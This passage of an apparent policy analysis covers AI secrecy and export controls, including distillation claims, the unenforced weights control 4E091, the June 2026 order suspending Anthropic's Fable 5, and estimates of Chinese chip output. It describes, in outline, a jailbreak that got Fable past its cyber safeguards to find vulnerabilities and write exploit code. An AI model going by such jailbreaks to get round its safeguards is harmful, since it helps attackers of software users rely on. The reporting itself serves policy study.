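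The published evidence doesn't settle this, and some of the agencies' dates are odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models.

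In February 2026 Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its models to three of the six companies. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total. But volume is a poor measure of how much distillation helps, because a small set of well-chosen examples near the end of training can improve a model considerably.

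The clearest way to measure how much distillation helped these companies would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but nobody has published such a comparison for them. Distillation has probably saved them months of work on particular skills, such as programming. It is less likely to be the main reason for their progress, because they also needed strong models to start from and had to train them efficiently on restricted chips.

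If the agencies are right, rivals can learn most of what they need from a product anyone can buy, so keeping weights and methods secret protects less than it seems to. A developer could prevent this by not selling its best model, but it would lose the revenue.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights of the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. In another RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. Controls therefore work only for a limited time, which governments should use to build defences and restrict the other things someone would need to do harm. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, those might include laboratory materials.

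Critics object that secrecy also keeps out people who might find problems. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best released model. The public knows about it mainly from the company's own risk report, which also raised the estimated risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Independent researchers can't check that estimate unless the company gives them access. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Reviewers sworn to confidentiality can examine an unpublished model, but there will be few of them, and the public has to trust their conclusions.

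Secrecy also concentrates power. If only a few hundred people in companies and government can use the strongest models, they gain an advantage over everyone else, who may not know enough to object. Strictly dividing information among employees makes this worse, because fewer of them see enough to recognise a problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, which matters more at the levels where staff can hardly discuss their work with one another.

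Keeping weights secret hinders safety research because outside researchers often need them to study what happens inside a model. They can use weaker models whose weights are public, but the results may not hold for the strongest ones. Many safety methods also make models more commercially useful, so it is hard to publish safety methods while keeping commercially valuable ones secret. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on human preferences, partly as safety research. It later helped to turn language models into useful commercial assistants. If the two companies had kept it secret, they might have gained a commercial lead, but other developers would have lacked one of the main techniques for making models behave as people want.

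It seems best to guard the weights of the strongest models closely and give independent reviewers secure access to them. Training methods need more selective secrecy. A developer could strictly compartmentalize only the few methods likely to give it a lead of more than a year, and publish those that mainly make models safer, even when competitors would also benefit.

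## Applying export controls to AI models

Secrecy protects a model only while its developer wants to keep it secret. When a government wants to restrict a model that the developer is willing to sell, export law is the obvious tool. The United States has tried using it on AI models twice, first with a control on weights that it never enforced and then with a June 2026 order that lasted 18 days.

### What export law can reach

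The legal position depends on what the foreign party receives. The table shows it as of early December 2026.

| What happens | Is it an export? | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends a file of weights abroad | Yes | Usually not |
| A foreign employee in the United States opens the file | Probably, as a deemed export | Usually not |
| A foreign customer sends questions to a hosted model | Probably not | No |
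| Someone abroad downloads published weights | No | No |

Sending weights out of the country is an export like any other transfer of technology. It rarely needs a licence because no entry on the control list covers weights. A developer would still need a licence to send weights to, for example, a company on the Entity List or certain military users.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving an employee access to the weights is probably a "release" of technology, because the weights and the model's design together make up the whole working model. If BIS restricted weights again, a developer would therefore need licences for some of its own staff. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the weights, so this kind of access is much harder to bring under export control law.

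The EAR do not cover published weights. They exclude most technology and software that the public can freely obtain and share, partly to protect free speech. This exclusion makes sense for scientific papers but is odd for models, because under a control on weights a developer might need a licence to send a file to one company in Brazil but not to post it publicly online.

### Entry 4E091

The Biden administration added model weights to the control list through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before the administration left office. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

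The threshold was high for its time. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

A company with 20,000 H100s would have needed nearly five months.

The rule required a licence for exports to every country, but it had generous exceptions. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export their closed weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology or equipment, so developers from other countries could not avoid it just by training at home.

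ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes how the entry dealt with open-weight models. It did not control their weights, and it also released any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open one. Suppose someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for closed models would have risen to that level automatically. A company that downloaded an open model and trained it further would have come under the control only if the extra training exceeded the higher of two limits:

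- 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations
- a quarter of the computing used for the most advanced open model, in this example 7.5 × 10²⁵

The floating threshold removed items without anyone having to decide to remove them, which solved a problem that the Pentagon's list of critical technologies had not. But it also gave foreign developers some influence over American policy, because a Chinese company could have loosened the control for everyone by publishing a very large model.

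Computing was a rough measure of ability even in January 2025. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the parameters a model uses at each step by the amount of text, and then by six. For DeepSeek's V3, that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is a thirtieth of the threshold, for a model that worried officials in Washington a great deal. Training methods were also improving. If the computing needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, then two years after a model had just reached the threshold, a developer could reproduce it with an eighth of the computing. A fixed threshold therefore lets more capable models through each year, while a fixed limit on chips has the opposite effect.

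BIS never had to deal with these problems, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster dates the formal repeal of 4E091 to 19 November 2026, so the entry was still in the regulations when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The department relied on other provisions. 4E091 would not have helped it much, since the entry covered weights, not questions and answers, and its exception would have let Anthropic send the weights to most countries.

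### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, which went on general sale, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and Fable identified software vulnerabilities. The government learned of this within days, reportedly from Amazon.

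The administration and Anthropic disagree about much of what happened that Friday. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source says the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. An official told Fox Business that the company had described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

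Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Its main requirement was that, until further notice, Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched Fable off for everyone.

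Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. BIS had sent "is informed" letters to chip companies fairly regularly, but those typically concerned particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter covered nearly everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident, including the company's own foreign staff.

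**The government's reasons** came out mostly through interviews and social media. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials described the order as a last resort. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports a concern that China might use the model or copy it by distillation. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made such assessments. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not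 reviewed this letter in the usual way.

Anthropic gave its account in two public statements. On the day of the order, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It also said that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over jailbreaks like this one would halt new releases across the industry.

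The second statement, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledges that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

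If these comparisons are right, the order kept very little from China, which could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. Officials still had some reason for concern on 12 June. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so someone who found a broader jailbreak could have reached abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell freely. Officials could not have known in three days whether the narrow jailbreak would lead to a broad one.

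Security teams using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems lost access overnight, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to reverse the order, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

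The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This finding is hard to reconcile with the same department's emergency shutdown, unless officials were mainly worried about how the company had responded.

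### The argument over access

In his letter, Lutnick treated both sending the model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign person as exports. Serving an ordinary foreign customer of Fable fits neither description well, because the customer receives only text.

BIS's earlier decisions mostly support the customer. In a 2016 rule, it said that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology inside it, and that neither does potential access that reveals nothing. Its 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing also support the customer, as does the exclusion of object code from the deemed export rule, which applies even though a foreign engineer could sometimes reconstruct the source code with a lot of work.

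Distillation is probably the government's best counterargument, because someone who can cheaply train a rival model on Fable's answers has received something valuable even without the weights. The object-code comparison is weaker here, because distillation takes much less skill than reconstructing a large program. But distillation copies some of a model's abilities without revealing how its developer built it, and the law covers the release of "technology", not of abilities in general.

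Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answer might itself be an export. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool. This theory avoids the question of release, because the customer receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted all answers, including help with a school essay. To defend that restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

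The letter also did not match the provisions it cited. One covers military-intelligence users and uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is difficult to see how it could justify barring a Canadian student. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and is a better fit. Loveless makes the government's case on this broader ground in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control.

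One possible defence for Anthropic was that the exclusion for published software covered its models, since hundreds of millions of people could use them. This defence doesn't seem strong, because the public could use Fable but not copy it or pass it on.

The Treasury's sanctions powers extend to services, and the Treasury has already used them to stop some cloud services to Russia. But the statute behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

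No court has settled whether hosted access to a model is an export. Anthropic complied with the order without suing. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The better reading of current law is that hosted access is not an export. The House of Representatives seems to have thought so when it passed its remote access bill in January, and BIS's November rule on data centres also did not classify remote use as an export.

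### Review before release

Since the summer of 2026 the government has also examined some models before developers release them. The legal basis is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

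On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune, and it was still unpublished in mid-October. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meetings and spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
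- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and access for employees is limited.
- Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.
- Open-weight models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.

The sources did not know which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether foreign governments could be among them.

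The review began before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The law firm Steptoe puts the group at about 20 approved organisations, with no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. It reportedly received approval for a general release on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to compulsory licensing. The think tank regularly opposes the administration, but Kessler's testimony supports its argument. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A company that declines a voluntary review will do so knowing what happened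 to Anthropic. The think tank also warns that a president could use a secret process to favour a political ally or punish a critic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author, notes that outsiders still don't know exactly which models the framework covers.

Reviewing a model before release is still better than recalling it afterwards, because before release a developer can repair a filter without cutting off customers. The case for classifying the tests is also reasonable, since a published test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. That argument doesn't apply to the review procedure, so the government could keep the test questions secret while publishing the definition of a covered model, the deadline for a decision and the appeal process.

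The exemption for open-weight models is the strangest feature. A developer can correct a hosted model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable, but not copies that others have downloaded, so an early review would be most useful for open-weight models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding these models to the review. The obstacle may be that the strongest ones are Chinese. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said American companies cooperate to stay in the government's good graces, and "China doesn't care about that." Reviewing only American open-weight models would slow down the developers the government most wants to compete with Chinese ones.

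### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has restricted the export of software that people wanted to publish before. Until the end of 1996 it classed most encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only weak versions, and the usual limit was a key of 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A computer that tried a million keys a second could test them all in under two weeks:

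2⁴⁰ ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.1 million seconds ≈ 13 days

In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, mostly using idle workstations. Americans could use 128-bit keys, and the same computers could not have tried all of those keys in the lifetime of the universe. Foreign customers preferred products without the 40-bit limit.

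Whether code could be exported also depended on its form. The State Department allowed the export of a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers, but refused to allow the export of a disk containing the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP therefore printed its source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish the source code with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. While the case was under way, the government moved encryption from the munitions rules to the EAR. The EAR otherwise excluded published material, but the government kept encryption software under control even after publication. Bernstein challenged the new rules too.

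In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as other mathematicians use equations, so a licence requirement restrained speech before publication. American courts allow such restraints only with strict safeguards, including clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, but the encryption rules let officials refuse a licence almost at will. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as speech.

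The court set the ruling aside when it agreed to rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. A judge dismissed what was left of Bernstein's case in 2003. In a law professor's case in 2000, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech but did not strike down the controls. As with *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article and the June order, the government gave up the restriction before it could lose a binding judgment on it.

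Model weights differ from encryption in ways that strengthen the government's case for controls. A competent student could write a strong cipher from a published description, but nobody can reproduce a leading model's weights without an enormous amount of computing. Encryption also mainly protected its users, and the weakened versions made for export left ordinary people exposed. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys of the 1990s. The encryption precedent is therefore a stronger warning against controlling open models and published methods than against controlling closed weights.

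### Are weights speech?

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. One argument that they are not is that nobody can read them. Other mathematicians could learn how Bernstein's cipher worked from his source code, but even a model's makers can learn very little from a list of a trillion numbers, which is mainly used to run a machine. In this respect weights are closer to object code than to source code.

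On the other side, researchers publish weights as a normal part of scientific exchange, so that colleagues can study and build on them. A model also produces language, and Americans have some right to receive information as well as express it. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes a call for lawsuits that go beyond the slogan "code is speech" and use the fact that this is a large *language* model. A customer who lost Fable in June might have a better claim based on the right to receive information than Anthropic would have over its unpublished weights.

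The government could restrict the release of model weights even if they were protected as speech. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did. A court could treat a model that helps people attack power grids the same way. The government would still need evidence of the harm and a restriction no broader than necessary.

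Vagle advises building free speech protections into any licensing system for weights without waiting for the courts. This seems right, and it would place little burden on the government. A company would want the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked even if free speech were not at issue. The June order had none of these safeguards. It gave no standard to meet and no deadline for a decision.

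### Where a control could act

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could try to apply them in four places.

| Point of control | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | The release of weights that nobody can recall | Models that foreign developers publish |
| Access to a hosted model | Misuse of that model, at once and reversibly | Downloaded or stolen copies |
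| Computing power | Training strong models and running them for millions of people | A downloaded model on a single server |
| Customers | Sales to known military users and companies | False names, resellers and shared accounts |

Other writers disagree about which of these points matters most. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, holds that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because inspectors can track goods by serial number but cannot track software. On that view, only controls on computing power would work. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the debate already overrates hardware and would pay more attention to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. An essay in Lawfare presents even the chip controls as a cautionary tale, because the gap with China narrowed while they were in force. It reports that on OpenRouter,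 a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent among the top models in 2026.

The OpenRouter figure reflects the popularity of cheap, open models more than their capability. A more useful number for policy comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which estimated that in July the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Restricting access to a closed American model can therefore delay foreign users by about that long, or not at all if other models can already do the same thing, as with the June jailbreak. Four months may be enough to repair the most important software if defenders keep their access, but the June order cut them off too.

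Software is hard to track, as R Street says, but a hosted model is an exception because its weights stay in a few data centres and the developer can see every request. The main difficulty is identifying the customer. A rule based on nationality failed at once because Anthropic had no way to check customers' nationality. Anthropic could more easily check where a business customer has its headquarters, the test BIS already applies to chip buyers. It could also require proof of identity only from customers who use the few dangerous functions.

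Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. One possible remedy is Anthropic's fix, in which an older model answers any request to Fable that the new filter blocks. The Commerce Department could have asked for a similar arrangement on 12 June, limited to cybersecurity questions, while CAISI examined the jailbreak.

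The government can control the file of an open-weight model itself only before publication. To do so, BIS would have to narrow the exclusion for published material, as it did with encryption in 1996, and would face the same kind of lawsuits. Such a control might be defensible if it applied to a model that independent tests had shown to be far more dangerous than anything already public, and if it came with a short deadline and a right to go to court. But it would cover only American developers, and Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

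China may restrict its open models itself. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on its AI technology, which alarmed the foreign start-ups and research institutions that depend on Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. If it did, foreigners would probably have to wait longer than four to seven months for an open model to match the best closed ones, and American restrictions on access would protect more than they do now.

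## Measuring the effect and deciding when to tighten or release

A control works if the rival makes less progress than it would have made without the control, but nobody can observe how much it would have made. Chinese companies make better chips and AI models now than they did in October 2022, when the United States began restricting advanced chips. Critics take this as proof that the controls failed, while supporters point out that Chinese companies still trail American ones. Neither fact shows whether the controls slowed Chinese companies down.

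### The missing comparison

effect of a control = rival's capability without the control − its capability with the control

Officials can roughly measure the second term but have to estimate the first. The best way to estimate it is to compare with something similar that the control did not affect. Gross could do this for wartime secrecy orders because thousands of inventions had spent different lengths of time under them. An official judging a chip control on China has to use weaker methods because there is no comparable country without the control.

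One way to estimate what a rival would have produced without the control is to extend the trend from before it, although demand for AI chips would have changed that trend anyway. Another is to find what limits the rival's production most and work out how much more it could make if it could buy that item freely. This method suits the control of a single stage because it needs assumptions about a few factories rather than a whole economy.

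An invented example shows how to weigh lead time against lost sales. Suppose a government bans sales of one machine to a rival, and its officials assume the following:

- The manufacturer loses $2 billion of sales a year but finds other buyers for a quarter of the machines, so the net loss is $1.5 billion.
- With the machine, the rival would have reached the capability in year 3. Under the ban it has to build its own machine, and gets there in year 8.
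- Without the ban, the rival would have kept buying until year 12, when its own machine would have been ready.
- The manufacturer makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales.

lead gained = 8 − 3 = 5 years

lost sales = 12 × $1.5 billion = $18 billion

lost profit = $18 billion × 0.3 = $5.4 billion

cost per year of lead = $5.4 billion ÷ 5 ≈ $1.1 billion

A third of the loss comes in years 9 to 12, after the lead is gone, because the ban pushed the rival to replace the manufacturer early. The government can compare the $1.1 billion with the cost of getting a year further ahead by funding research.

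The result depends mostly on when the rival would have succeeded with the machine, which is the date officials know least about. If the rival is short of engineers and would have needed until year 7 even with the machine, the ban gains only one year for the full $5.4 billion. The example treats every year of lead as equally valuable and leaves out foreign suppliers and retaliation.

### What listings cost American suppliers

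*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) measures what happens to American companies when BIS puts one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. The economists matched the lists with a database of suppliers and their customers, then compared the affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after.

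In the 20 days after a listing, the shares of the 156 affected suppliers fell by an average of 2.5 per cent relative to the returns expected from wider market movements. The average company lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion. Revenue fell by 8.6 per cent compared with similar companies, and employment by 6.6 per cent. Banks cut term loans to the affected suppliers and charged them higher interest. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which is some evidence that controls do not reduce investment in the industry they protect, though it does not show whether research spending fell.

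After three years, the suppliers had not replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. They also ended relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed 50 to 75 per cent more often than the comparison group did. The listings therefore restricted more trade than officials had asked for, presumably because the suppliers feared that an unlisted customer might resell to a listed company or be listed next.

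The $130 billion figure is the average loss multiplied by 156, and it reflects what investors expected, not what the companies went on to lose. The revenue and employment figures leave out 17 suppliers whose shares fell furthest at a later listing, although Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results with them included. The company accounts end in 2022. Nvidia has since had more buyers than it could supply, so the difficulty of replacing Chinese customers varies by product and year.

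### The dispute over satellites

The loss was larger in commercial satellites, but its cause is less clear. Congress moved communications satellites from the Commerce Department's rules to the munitions rules in March 1999, after allegations that two American companies had passed technology to China while launching satellites on Chinese rockets.

These sources agree that American manufacturers then lost ground, but their estimates of the loss vary widely. Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*, put the manufacturers' share of geostationary satellite contracts at 75 per cent from 1995 to 1999 and 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000. The Space Review, an online magazine, put the share at 83 per cent before the change and 50 per cent after. Breaking Defense cites estimates from a think tank, that the American share of space commerce fell from about 70 per cent to less than 30 per cent by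 2008, and from a trade association, that manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009.

Other things were changing too. Mowry, who was arguing the industry's case, noted that worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing was also falling. European manufacturers had improved, and the weak euro made their satellites cheaper. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a few contracts can move the share by ten points, and seven months is a very short period to judge by.

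The Space Review concluded that the rules were a significant cause but not the only one. Its best evidence is that Chinese operators, the customers the rules affected most, had bought no satellites covered by the American rules since 1999. It would help to know American manufacturers' share of sales to American operators, who did not need an export licence. If that share fell as much as their share abroad, the rules can't have been the main cause. Without that comparison, it seems reasonable to blame the rules for a good part of the loss, but the $21 billion shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

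### Computing power in China and the United States

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated these shares from customs records and added the chips China makes itself.

Counting by owner gives a lower figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which relies on company earnings, analysts and press reports, found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. This excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then, about a third of the computing power in China, though the number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate would raise the Chinese share to about 7.5 per cent. Neither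 method counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the United States' share at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, but only of the large systems in its dataset.

Each of these estimates relies partly on inference. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, and Epoch AI treats the difference as a possible sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia to estimate the site's power supply, and from that its computing power. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American site.

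It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the controls. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and the other newly restricted destinations had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying a fifth of the world's AI chips, it would now have about twice the computing power it does. This estimate may exaggerate the effect of the controls, since American companies have increased their spending enormously for other reasons. But it suggests that the controls have greatly reduced China's computing power.

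### How many chips Huawei can make

The bottleneck method is well suited to estimating chip output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. It added up the memory available for each chip model to get this figure, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production most. The last column of the table converts the chips into H100 equivalents by dividing their total processing performance (TPP) by that of an H100.

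| Huawei chip | Likely source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary Chinese memory, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's total output is equal to about 880,000 H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch's most favourable assumptions for Huawei raise that only to 6 per cent. The comparison uses the chips' specified performance, and Huawei's software probably gets less out of its chips than Nvidia's does. But it also leaves out China's other chip designers.

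The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, as Epoch AI found, which gives a way to express the gap as time:

log(23,000,000 ÷ 880,000) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 3.6 years

The table also shows the effect of the HBM control. Huawei depends on foreign HBM for about two-thirds of its chips that use HBM, and its stockpile is running out. If it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. However, the control is becoming somewhat less effective. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. From then on, the modest performance of each chip, which results mainly from the controls on lithography, will increasingly hold Huawei back.

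### Why Chinese models are so close

Chinese models are months behind American ones. Analysts usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, which is nearly the same as the gap between Chinese and American models because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. They take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model with the same score, and count the months between the two releases.

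The measured gap depends on the tests used. Epoch AI used its own index of many tests and put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and gives 2 to 3.5 months for mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All three comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

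A single release can change the measured gap. In the second of these comparisons, the gap is widest for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, at almost ten months. The LessWrong post finds the smallest gap a month later, when DeepSeek released R1.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) likewise judges China to be level with the G7 countries and their partners in models but well behind in semiconductors and cloud computing. A country can be three years behind in chip output and only months behind in models for several reasons.

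The first is that no developer trains a model on a whole country's chips. American companies also use their chips to serve a much larger business. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so a Chinese developer can devote a larger share of its small supply of chips to its next model. It can also rent chips abroad.

Followers also need less computing than the leader, but the general improvement in methods explains only a little of the saving. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer working four months behind the leader still needs 71 per cent as much as the leader did. Followers save more by distillation and by skipping experiments that failed elsewhere.

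The shortage of chips still slows Chinese developers down. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek's models still ran mostly on Western hardware when serving users. A country with a tenth of the world's computing power can build a model almost as good as the leader's, but it can run far fewer copies. That difference matters more as companies and armies use more AI agents.

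Whether the chip controls are working depends on their purpose. They have effectively limited the amount of computing power in China but have done little to keep China from having a strong AI model. If officials never recorded which of these goals a control was meant to serve, they can call it either a success or a failure.

### How the computer limits of the 1990s expired

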